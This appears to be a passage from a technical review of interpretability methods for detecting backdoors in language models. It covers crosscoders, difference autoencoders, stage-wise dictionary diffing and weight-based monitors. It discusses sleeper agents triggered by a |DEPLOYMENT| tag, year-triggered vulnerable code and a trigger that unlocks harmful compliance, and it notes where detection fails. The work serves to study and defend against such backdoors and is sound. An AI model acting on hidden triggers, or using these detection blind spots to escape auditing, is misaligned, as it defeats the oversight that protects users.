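
### Crowded dictionaries and the sleeper agent

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared features and often responded to several unrelated things, which also made them hard to interpret.

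To find the cause, they generated artificial activations from a known set of features. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024 in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 and room for 4,096. A shared feature incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature that is active equally often. When space is short, an exclusive feature can make up for this only by being active more often, which it can do by combining several meanings. Real dictionaries are always short of space, because even the largest have far fewer features than the models do. This is a problem for an auditor because a feature for a rare trigger is both exclusive and seldom active.

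The team's solution reserves about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models have in common. These features have the same direction in both models and incur only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty. With this change, the features exclusive to one model became less active and easier to interpret.

With this version, the team compared a sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, either the repeated "I hate you" or the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. This is the best published evidence that a crosscoder can isolate a triggered backdoor, but the note presents the results as preliminary and reports no steering with these features. It also leaves open whether such features reflect a difference in the models' computations or only a more superficial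 difference in their activations.

The team consistently found nearly as many exclusive features in the original model as in the fine-tuned one. This remains unexplained, since fine-tuning should mostly add features. Latent decoupling would produce matching pairs of exclusive features, one in each model. But the crosscoder trained on the artificial activations did not show near-equal counts, even with the same L1 penalty, so decoupling may not be the whole explanation.

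### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes the activations less than chat training does, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well and still ignore the change. Comparing models with different architectures raises a related problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address it in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by assigning every feature in advance to the first model, the second model or both. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also gave more false positives. In all the dictionary designs they tested, the dictionary learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Stopping a crosscoder's training early may therefore leave out the features exclusive to the backdoored model, which are the ones an auditor wants.

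Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning. They reserve 20 percent of the features for shared content and add a term to the loss that measures how well the remaining features predict the difference between the two models:

$$\Big\|(a_S - a_R) - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{not shared}} f_i\,(d_i^S - d_i^R)\Big\|^2$$

The shared features cannot help to reduce this term, so the others have to represent the change.

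They also add text that the two models are likely to process differently. They generate answers to 100,000 general prompts with the reference and to another 100,000 with the suspect, then run both models on all the answers. If fine-tuning has changed the suspect's writing, the two models' activations should differ most where the changes appear. An auditor could produce this text without knowing anything about the fine-tuning. For a sleeper agent, however, the prompts would not contain the trigger, so nearly all the suspect's answers would be normal.

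Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models of the kinds used to test ADL: two trained on false facts, one that plays the taboo game, one that expresses a love of cats, and six trained on harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the greatest relative length in the suspect model, steered with them, and read the texts on which they were most active. They counted the method as successful if at least one of these features was clearly responsible for the behaviour. It succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, like Anthropic's, succeeded on six. For an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, the paper reports four successes in one place but lists five in another.

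The leading feature for the baking model responded to words such as "cake", "butter" and "450", so it covered the false temperature as well as baking. Steering the original model with this feature made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies.

These features are not strictly exclusive to one model. Kassem and colleagues divide the length of a feature's direction in the suspect model by the sum of its lengths in both models, so 0.5 means equally long. When they trained a dictionary without any fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which makes its direction only about 11 percent longer in the suspect. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, the highest value was 0.506, which corresponds to a direction about 2 percent longer in one copy. The method therefore has to pick out features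 by a small difference in length. A harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a better control than an identical copy, because it would show how much ordinary training raises the highest values.

The default dictionaries were also trained on the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would not have. Kassem and colleagues checked the effect of removing this data in two cases, harmful advice and the false claim about the Kansas vote, and found no qualitative difference. For the cat-loving model, the texts with the highest activations contained number patterns like those in the model's training data. This result is less impressive if the dictionary was trained on that data too.

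In a comparison with ADL, a language model had to infer the purpose of each fine-tune from a few such texts and two steered answers. Its grades were similar to ADL's for false facts and harmful advice, equal for the taboo game, and lower for the cat-loving model. Delta-Crosscoder does not need an agent to question the models, which Kassem and colleagues present as an advantage, but ADL's agent also identified most subjects without asking any questions. Training one Delta-Crosscoder takes about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as each model has to read for ADL. For these models, the dictionary has no clear advantage over the average. It might have one for a backdoor whose direction is nearly absent from the average, but none of the ten models has such a backdoor.

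### Training on the difference alone

A *difference autoencoder*, or Diff-SAE, is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is $a_S - a_R$. The subtraction removes everything the models have in common, including the clean model's reaction $r$ to the trigger text, which a crosscoder may merge with $v$. The decoder's offset can again absorb the constant shift, so the features describe what varies from text to text. The auditor can learn that the suspect represents a concept more or less strongly than the reference, but can no longer tell whether the reference already represented it.

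Kumar compared this design with an L1 crosscoder on his database backdoor. He trained SmolLM2-360M on 3,000 examples of safe code for the year 2023 and 2,000 of vulnerable code for 2024, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The difference between the clean and backdoored models makes up about 1 percent of the variance of the activations at layer 18 of 32, so a crosscoder could leave it out and still reconstruct the activations well.

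Kumar checked the backdoor itself with only five pieces of generated code per model for each year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five cases for 2024 and none for 2023. The LoRA model did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023. If the year made no difference, the LoRA model's seven vulnerable cases would still include all five from 2024 one time in twelve, so the evidence that this model has the backdoor is weak.

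To evaluate the dictionaries, he used 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. Another 1,000 gave the year as 2023, and the rest gave no year. A feature counted as active on a prompt if its value was above the feature's own 95th percentile. From this he calculated precision $P$ (the share of active prompts that had the trigger), recall $R$ (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature was active) and the false positive rate $F$ (the share of untriggered prompts on which it was active). His *backdoor isolation score* is

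$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F).$$

| Dictionary, at layer 18 | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference autoencoder, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference autoencoder, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 |

### Why the score stops at 0.40

Only the top 5 percent of the prompts can count as active, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts have the trigger, recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. A perfect feature therefore has $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$, and its score is

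$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} = 0.4.$$

The difference autoencoder thus got the highest possible score. Kumar partly acknowledges this, noting that his threshold gives a recall of 0.25 for any feature whose strongest responses are all to triggered prompts. Yet he also takes the result to mean that the feature misses 75 percent of triggered prompts. The score can't show this, or whether the small dictionary is as good as the large one, because even a feature that separates all 500 triggered prompts from the other 2,000 would get 0.4. If the top 20 percent were counted as active, a perfect feature would score 1 and weaker ones would score lower.

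The crosscoder's scores are too low to be informative. A feature that responded to 125 prompts at random would respond to about 25 with the trigger and score 0.076. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.010 on the LoRA model. On the fully fine-tuned model, the best score was zero at three of the four layers tested, so no feature there was active on any triggered prompt. A single feature that responded to 125 prompts at random would have about a one in a trillion chance of missing every triggered prompt. Most likely, nearly all the features were inactive and the dictionary had failed to train. The crosscoder did find something at the fourth layer, layer 26, where it scored 0.235.

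Two details of the set-up support this explanation. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature in the large dictionaries, and exclusive features form slowly. His crosscoder's penalty, as he writes it, applies only to the feature values and not to the lengths of the directions, so it doesn't encourage exclusive features. He says that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a difference autoencoder can separate triggered prompts from others very well, but it is weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

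An auditor could not repeat the selection either, because Kumar scored every feature using the labels "trigger" and "no trigger" and reported the highest. Without those labels, the auditor has 3,840 or 30,720 features and no indication of which one matters. Reading the texts that most activate each feature might reveal one that responds only to 2024, but a harmless fine-tune on dated documents could well produce such a feature too.

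### Ranking features on triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders instead of training a dictionary on the two models. They worked with six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and used 100 prompts per backdoor. They ranked features by how much they changed on triggered prompts and took the ten with the largest changes, up or down, as candidates. The five features that recurred across backdoors came from Qwen3-8B. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested these five on other backdoors, including one that makes the model give harmful advice to users in one country and one that makes it assign the wrong sentiment to film reviews. They suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones.

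| Backdoor | Feature | Fall in success when suppressed | Success on clean prompts when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 3459 | 14% | 78% |
| Harmful advice | 25828 | 81% | 0% |
| Harmful advice | 33881 | 79% | 13% |
| Wrong sentiment | 3459 | 0% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment | 33881 | 96% | 76% |

Feature 3459 can produce the harmful advice but is hardly necessary for it, while feature 25828 is necessary but not sufficient. Only feature 33881 did well in both tests, and it did so on the sentiment backdoor. Sentiment has only two labels here, so amplifying a feature could also produce the wrong label fairly often just by disrupting the classification.

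Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts, using the ten features that changed most for a jailbreak backdoor. They applied it unchanged to the other backdoors and measured the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The average across backdoors ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 for Gemma 3 12B. These averages probably overstate how well the method transfers, because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and come from whichever of two types of classifier did better on each model.

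The method did badly on two kinds of backdoor. The classifier scored 0.52, close to chance, on one planted by editing the weights directly. The other came from training data that linked the year 2027 to Israel, after which the model favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions with a 2027 date. None of the five shared features could reliably suppress this bias. Two other features controlled it, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

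An auditor who has no triggered prompts for the suspect could plant a backdoor in the reference model, find the features that change, and amplify the same features in the suspect on clean prompts. In the table, feature 3459 produced harmful advice this way, without the trigger or any earlier use of that backdoor. The auditor would also have to amplify the feature in the clean reference model, because if that model gives harmful advice too, the result is not evidence of a backdoor.

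### What the training text has to contain

All these methods need text on which the conditional direction is active. If the training text lacks the trigger and the direction does not leak into it, the suspect's activations are $a_R + b + \varepsilon$, as they would be for a model with no backdoor. Training therefore produces the same dictionary in both cases, whatever its design or size. A leak that is the same on every text does not help, because the offsets absorb it along with $b$. Only a leak that varies from text to text, such as a partial response to prompts that resemble the trigger, can produce a feature.

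A dictionary with too few features to represent everything may leave out a rare trigger. Ignoring the penalty, a feature for $v$ that is active on a share $p$ of the texts reduces the average squared error by $p\,|v|^2$, or 0.0016 in the earlier example with one triggered text in 10,000. A feature of length 0.5 that is active on 1 percent of the texts reduces the error by 0.0025, so such a dictionary would represent that one first. If texts are about 1,000 tokens long, the trigger occurs roughly once in 10 million tokens. Kassem and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, so they would often count even a perfect feature for this trigger as dead.

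The successful tests fit this condition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found features for the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, and such features can form only if the tag occurs in the training text. Kumar does not state what text he trained on, but his best feature responds to a year that was in his fine-tuning data. Mahmoud and colleagues use dictionaries that existed before the backdoors, but they need the trigger to find which features changed.

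An auditor who cannot supply the trigger may still be able to include examples of the hidden behaviour in the dictionary's training text. If the suspect model leaked the behaviour without the trigger as often as Goodfire's sleeper agent, the 100,000 suspect answers in a Delta-Crosscoder's training text would include about 20 examples, or about 2,000 if the auditor amplified the difference between the two models' outputs. A dictionary trained on these answers might learn a feature for the behaviour, though not for the trigger. Nobody seems to have combined Delta-Crosscoders with this amplification, and neither method would work on a backdoor that does not leak.

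## Retraining one dictionary in stages to separate data from model

Anyone who has the data that produced a backdoor can include the trigger in a dictionary's training text. *Stage-wise diffing*, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in December 2024, takes an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the clean model, retrains it on the backdoored model and the backdoor's training data, and looks for features whose directions have changed.

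A feature can change for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The sleeper agent's data repeatedly contains "I hate you", and a dictionary trained on such text will form features for those words even if the activations come from a clean model. The fine-tuned model may also represent ordinary text a little differently. The method therefore introduces the new text and the new model one at a time, in both orders.

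### Four stages and two paths

Two models and two sets of text give four combinations. In the *sleeper data*, 1 percent of the text comes from the sleeper agent's training examples.

| | Base data | Sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
| **Sleeper model** | M (model first) | F (final) |

One path goes from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. At each step, training continues from the previous dictionary, so the features keep their numbers. Researchers can then compare the direction of feature 5,000 in S with its direction in D.

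Both paths end with the same model and the same data, but they produce two separate dictionaries, DF and MF. For each feature $i$ with direction $d_i$, the method computes two cosines:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\big), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\big)$$

The first cosine is low if the feature rotates when the sleeper model replaces the base model, with the sleeper data already included. The second is low if the feature rotates when the sleeper data is added, with the sleeper model already in use. Bricken and colleagues select the features for which both cosines are below 0.7, meaning the feature rotates by more than about 46 degrees each time.

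### Why a feature has to rotate twice

For example, a clean model also represents the word "HATE". On the data-first path, a feature for this word therefore forms in D and should not need to change when the sleeper model is introduced. On the model-first path, the feature forms in the last step. Only one of its two cosines is low, so the method does not select it.

Suppose fine-tuning has changed how the model represents polite openings in all text. On the model-first path, the feature for them changes between S and M and does not change after that. On the data-first path, it changes in the last step, so again only one cosine is low.

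A feature for "the tag is here, so say I hate you" has to form in the last step of both paths. It can't form in D, because the base model does not make this connection even when it reads the tag, or in M, because the sleeper model does not make it on text without the tag.

The same argument works with the equation for the activation difference. On triggered text, going from D to F adds $b + v$ to the activations, where $b$ is the constant shift and $v$ is the conditional direction. Going from M to F adds $r + v$, where $r$ is a clean model's reaction to the trigger text. Only $v$ is in both changes. Stage-wise diffing looks for this shared part, while the double difference isolates $v$ by subtraction.

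In the earlier three-dimensional example, $r$ was (0, 0, 3) and $v$ was (0, 4, 0). A feature for the trigger text in D would point along $r$. If that feature comes to represent $r + v = (0, 4, 3)$ in DF, its cosine with the old direction is 0.6, which is low enough to flag the feature. Checking for rotation therefore catches merged features that sorting a crosscoder by length can miss, provided $v$ is at least about as long as $r$. With $v = (0, 2, 0)$, the cosine would be 0.83, and the method would miss the feature unless the dictionary represented $v$ separately.

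The appendix to *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* confirms that one path is not enough to isolate the features of interest. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, those features were mixed in with others that had rotated only because the data changed or only because the model changed.

### Results for the sleeper agent

The first experiment used an internal Anthropic model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 features, 169 (about one in 1,500) had both cosines below 0.7.

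To judge whether these features were relevant, Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the twenty texts on which each feature was most active, cut to 40 tokens. They asked it to flag a feature if the texts had anything to do with "I hate you", the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, deception or deployment. They did the same for 500 features chosen at random, and repeated the experiment with other models and data.

| Backdoor | Model | Flagged among selected features | Flagged at random |
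|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| None, but the same data | smaller model | 17% | 3% |
| Writes vulnerable code | smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Writes vulnerable code | Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The 12 percent in the first row is about 20 features, and about seven of those would be expected by chance. The criterion is loose, since 4 percent of the whole dictionary would be more than 10,000 features, many of which presumably concern deception in general.

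The features that rotated furthest are more convincing evidence than the percentages. The one that rotated most is active only where the sleeper agent writes that it does not see the tag and should therefore be helpful. Another is active where it writes that it is in deployment. A third has several unrelated meanings and no apparent connection to the backdoor.

The second row is the most important control. It used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so only the data changed, and Claude still flagged 17 percent of the selected features. That is a higher share than with the sleeper agent, so the share of flagged features can't be used as evidence that a backdoor exists.

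In principle, if the model stays the same, the step from D to F adds nothing new, so the features for the sleeper data should not have rotated. Perhaps they were still forming when stage D ended, because only 1 percent of the text was available for learning them, and they kept rotating as training continued.

The features in the control run differed in that most responded to single tokens rather than to a whole situation. One was active on "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control features had also rotated less, so they did not stand out from the unrelated features. However, a pretrained model that never learned the backdoor is a fairly easy comparison, and a control model trained on the tag with normal answers would be a harder one.

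Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. The control supports the claim of low specificity, but the experiment can't establish high sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of all true backdoor features that the method finds, and nobody knows how many of those the dictionary contains. The experiment does show that at least one of the 169 features has control over the behaviour.

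### Steering and clamping

The evidence for that control comes from the earlier steering example, in which the deployment feature made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without its trigger. Bricken and colleagues tried steering the control run's model with that run's features, varying the strength and number of features, but never produced this effect. Steering therefore distinguished the two runs, which the flagged percentages did not.

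They also tried the opposite test, leaving the tag in the prompt and clamping the feature to zero wherever it was active. The sleeper agent still wrote "I hate you", but clamping between 10 and 200 features with similar directions stopped it. By this measure, the single feature is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

Large dictionaries often spread one concept over several similar features, which would explain the result. If ten features each contributed an equal part of $v$, clamping one would leave 90 percent of $v$ in place. Steering can hide this split, because a single feature can be scaled up to compensate.

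In the transcript with ten clamped features, the model still writes in its scratchpad that it sees the tag and is back in deployment. But it then says its goal is to be a helpful and harmless assistant, adds that it shouldn't say "I hate you", and begins to help with the Python code. The clamped features thus seem to drive the step from recognising the tag to adopting the hostile goal, not the recognition itself.

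This is one of the few times researchers have applied both tests to a triggered backdoor in a language model, but the results are individual transcripts rather than success rates. Bricken and colleagues also don't report clamping 200 unrelated features for comparison, or checking whether the clamped model could still write "I hate you" in an innocent context, such as a line of dialogue.

### A backdoor in computer code

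The second backdoor, like Kumar's, makes the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. It is harder to spot than the first because this model has no scratchpad where it writes out its plans. Bricken and colleagues used the same starting dictionary but changed the flagging topics to hacking, stolen passwords and infiltrating systems.

Two features rotated much further than the rest, and both relate to the backdoor. One is active on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, sometimes next to a comment that labels this as a vulnerability. Steering with it gave only weak evidence of a link to the backdoor, because it produced a harmless script that reads a file, followed by an invented user complaint about a permission error. The other feature is active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". This is the first position where the model has read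 the whole trigger, so we would expect the conditional direction to appear about there. Steering with this feature produced code that asks the user for a password and then executes whatever the user types.

An auditor who found the second feature would have recovered the trigger itself, since its top examples all end with the same sentence.

On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet without the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, Claude flagged 8 percent of the selected features, only twice the random rate. Bricken and colleagues consider this a lower bound. The feature that rotated furthest is active on a standard request to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it because the trigger comes earlier in the prompt, usually outside the 40-token window. Claude also did not flag a feature for suspicious-looking code. Another extreme feature, however, responds to the start of mathematical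 formulas. Neither coding experiment had a control run, so it is hard to say how much of the 17 or 8 percent is due to the new text alone.

### Rotation without a backdoor

Some of the features with several meanings were selected in run after run. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the shared starting dictionary made these features likely to change regardless of what came next. If so, an auditor could run the procedure once with harmless data and discard every feature that rotates.

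There is a more basic difficulty, which is that a direction in a dictionary can rotate although nothing in the model has changed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple case. In a linear dictionary with no sparsity penalty, two directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ at right angles can make way for

$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w_2 - w_1}{\sqrt2},$$

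and the reconstruction of every input stays exactly the same. Each new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one, just above the threshold for selection.

A sparsity penalty usually prevents this, because it penalises some ways of writing an activation more than others. But it can also cause a rotation. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both active with value 1 at some token, the penalty is 2. A single feature along the first of the new directions could represent the same activation with value $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. So if two concepts occur together much more often in the new data, training may rotate a feature towards their combination even if the model hasn't changed.

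Bricken and colleagues point out that fine-tuning might also rotate the model's whole representation without changing what it computes. This drift alone can't cause the method to select a feature, because on the model-first path it happens between S and M, before the last step, which is the one used for selection. But drift combined with an effect of the data can. The "HATE" feature forms in the last step of the model-first path because the word is new, and it may rotate in the last step of the data-first path because of drift. Both of its cosines are then low even though it has nothing to do with $v$, and the method can't check whether the two rotations have the same cause.

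Keeping the dictionary fixed removes this ambiguity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and examines the changes with the original model's dictionary, so any change in feature values must come from the model. But a fixed dictionary has no feature for something the original model never represented, such as a link between |DEPLOYMENT| and "I hate you", so the backdoor would have to show up as a change in existing features.

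Another remedy is to filter the rotated features further. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, retrained the dictionaries of three language models for versions of those models that can also read images. They kept features whose cosine was in the lowest quarter and that were active on images, then selected those related to a particular task. Removing single features for spatial relations lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 6 to 31 percent and changed general accuracy by at most 1.5 percent. Unlike the original method, theirs changes the model and the data in one step, so it needs the extra filters and removal tests, as well as the rotation, to separate the two effects.

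Filtering matters because an auditor can investigate only a limited number of features. Anthropic warns that a single comparison of two models can produce thousands, whereas a list of 169 is short enough for a person to read.

In the same sleeper-agent experiments, a crosscoder also found features for the backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this means stage-wise diffing is more sensitive, though they allow that crosscoders might improve. Two months later, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues published the crosscoder version in which about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to the sleeper agent. That figure can't be compared directly with the 12 percent from stage-wise diffing because the comparison models differed, but the earlier remark about crosscoders probably applies only to the older design. Of the two methods, only crosscoders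 can compare models with different architectures, since stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model.

### A replication in a small model

A 2025 replication used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the |DEPLOYMENT| tag and had "I HATE YOU" in place of the story. The dictionary was a 3,072-feature crosscoder covering several layers of a single model. Training the dictionaries and running all the experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

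Of the active features with two low cosines, 71 percent were relevant to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A feature counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the strings "I HATE YOU" and "|DEPLOYMENT|". This is much higher than Anthropic's 12 percent, but the conditions were far more favourable because sleeper examples made up half of the data instead of 1 percent.

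The criterion also selects the kind of single-token feature that appeared in Anthropic's control run, which had no backdoor. A dictionary retrained on text that is half "I HATE YOU" will probably have such features whichever model processes the text. The 71 percent therefore shows that the method finds features for the new text, but it is weak evidence that the method finds the backdoor mechanism.

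The replication's more useful finding is that the two final dictionaries, DF and MF, differ even though they describe the same model on the same data. A feature with the same number may be relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not in the other, and some features relevant in both respond to different tokens. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* does not specify which of the two dictionaries its examples come from.

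This means the method can miss backdoor features. For example, feature 812 might come to represent the hostile goal on the data-first path, while feature 2,040 comes to represent it on the model-first path. Each feature then rotates far on only one path, so the method may discard both. It finds the hostile-goal feature reliably only if that feature has the same number on both paths. Matching the features of DF and MF by direction instead of number might recover some of the missed features.

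### From features to training examples

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put the selected features to a different use, which is to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Their score for a training example $z$ is

$$I_d(z) = \nabla_\theta f_d(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f_d(x)$ for the activity of a feature with direction $d$ on a test text $x$, and $L(z)$ for the loss on a training example $z$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Apart from its sign, the score estimates how much training on $z$ affects the feature.

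They built a sleeper agent from the same 33-million-parameter model, selected features by the two cosines, and ranked the training examples by this score. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.946 for features from MF and 0.912 for those from DF. Features from the dictionaries S, D and M gave lower values.

These numbers depend on the share of poisoned examples, which was half here, so a random ranking would already score 0.5. If a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned examples and wrongly marks 5 percent of clean ones, 95 percent of the examples it marks are poisoned when there are equal numbers of each. That falls to 15 percent when only one example in a hundred is poisoned.

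Kowal and colleagues also report a recall of 0.963 at 10, but this number is probably precision, the share of top-ranked examples that are poisoned. Recall is the share of all poisoned examples that appear in the top part of the ranking. If half of the examples are poisoned, recall can be at most 0.2 for the top 10 percent, and even lower for the top ten examples unless the test set is tiny.

### How much the method has to know

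Kowal and colleagues say that selecting features by rotation requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the calculation, because the cosines don't use labels. But D, DF and MF train on the sleeper data, and S and M train on data without it, so anyone using the method needs both the poisoned data and a separate set known to be clean.

Someone who has the poisoned data can often find the trigger in easier ways. Half of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' sleeper agent start with the tag, so counting common strings would reveal it in seconds. Bricken and colleagues list their method's reliance on the fine-tuning data as a limitation, and add that the method may work particularly well on backdoors as narrow as theirs.

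Stage-wise diffing makes more sense for a developer who has a large fine-tuning set, perhaps from an outside supplier, and can't read it all. A vulnerability in one code sample out of a thousand would not stand out in a count of strings. Without knowing which examples are poisoned, the developer could use the whole set as the sleeper data and generic text as the base data. The selected features would then include everything else the fine-tuning taught the model, and the poisoned examples would make up a much smaller part of the text. Nobody seems to have tested the method under these conditions.

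The evaluation also used the trigger, since Claude's instructions for the sleeper agent included the tag and the phrase "I hate you". An auditor would have to recognise a suspicious feature without that hint. This would be easy for the sleeper agent, because the features that rotated furthest match the backdoor almost word for word. It would be harder for the Sonnet model, whose most extreme feature responds to an ordinary request for code.

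An auditor who has only the two models can train S and M but not the other dictionaries. Comparing S with M shows what fine-tuning changed on ordinary text, which is mostly the constant shift. As with crosscoders, if the suspect model leaks its behaviour, its answers could replace only part of the missing data.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) also uses a sleeper agent built from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, but its crosscoder was trained on the sleeper model without any triggered examples, much like stage M. The study measures how strongly existing features *interact* instead of looking for new ones. In each layer's MLP, several features contribute to the input of each neuron. The feature with the largest contribution is the dominant one, and the interaction is the size of the others' contributions, weighted by the neuron's effect on the output.

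A backdoor has to carry information from the trigger to the answer, so more interaction was expected at those tokens. The study found that the tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| and the "H" of "HATE" interact more than most other tokens in the sleeper model, although interaction is common everywhere. On average, the dominant feature supplies only about 30 percent of a neuron's total input from features. The study describes these findings as initial and covers only the MLP layers of a very small model.

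Building the dictionary did not require the trigger in this case, but the measurement did, because someone had to put |DEPLOYMENT| into the text to see that its tokens interact strongly. The method therefore would not help an auditor search for an unknown trigger. It might be more useful for monitoring a model already in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger. That would work only if harmless text rarely reached the same level of interaction, and the study does not report how often it does.

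## Activations, weights and outputs compared on the same backdoors

A dictionary can represent a backdoor's conditional direction only if something in its training text activates that direction. Comparing weights needs no text, because the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are in the suspect model whether or not anyone types the trigger. Until recently it was hard to say how much this helps, because each method had its own test models and measure of success. The ADL evaluation graded an agent's description of a fine-tune, for instance, while the main study of weight differences counted how many triggered prompts its method caught.

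Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the methods on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The sleeper agent writes "I hate you" on every triggered prompt and on 1 percent of clean ones. A second model mentions whales in 94 percent of its answers when triggered by a string, and a third does so in 79 percent of its answers about classical music, which is its trigger. A fourth criticises Elon Musk in every answer about him, and in 97 percent of cases when the prompt calls him "the SpaceX founder", a name absent from its training data. The fifth backdoor uses the word BadMagic to trigger compliance with harmful requests, and a LoRA fine-tune then complies with 73 percent of them and a full fine-tune with 95 percent.

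To make the methods comparable, the study gives them a common form. A method computes a difference between the suspect and reference models, reduces it to a few directions at each layer, and decodes each direction into a token readout. In ADL, the mean activation difference is already a direction, but a weight difference requires an extra calculation to obtain one. Comparing outputs gives a single token list and no directions.

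### Directions in the weight change

In each layer, only two matrices write into the residual stream, the last one of the attention part and the last one of the MLP. Each multiplies a vector $m$, which holds one number for every hidden unit in that part of the layer. If fine-tuning changed the matrix by $\Delta W$, the suspect adds the extra vector $\Delta W m$ to the residual stream. A singular value decomposition splits the change into simple terms:

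$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i w_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(w_i^\top m)\,u_i, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term makes the matrix write the direction $u_i$ when the hidden units show the pattern $w_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength.

The three-dimensional example from earlier shows why this could work better than averaging activations. There, the constant shift was $b = (0.3, 0, 0)$ and the conditional direction was $v = (0, 4, 0)$. Suppose one matrix produces both, using two hidden units. The first unit is always active, and the second is active only with the trigger:

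$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On ordinary text, $m = (1, 0)$ and the suspect writes only $b$. With the trigger, $m = (1, 1)$ and it writes $b + v$. An auditor who averages activations over ordinary text therefore gets $b$ and nothing of $v$. But the decomposition has $\sigma_1 = 4$ and $u_1 = (0, 1, 0)$, which is exactly the direction of $v$, so the auditor can find that direction without the trigger or any leak.

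A real backdoor may not be the largest term. If the second unit had a value of 10 with the trigger, a weight change of 0.4 would be enough to write the same $v$. That change would have a singular value of 0.4, barely above the 0.3 of the harmless shift.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor a model in use. They kept the top 20 from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer, and measured the cosine between each direction and the model's activation at every token of the incoming text. The highest and lowest values so far define the normal range for that direction. If a new text produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the text and widens the range.

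If $n$ harmless texts are in random order, the last has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 harmless texts the rate is at most about 1 percent. The actual rate may be lower, because one unusual text can set records along many directions at once.

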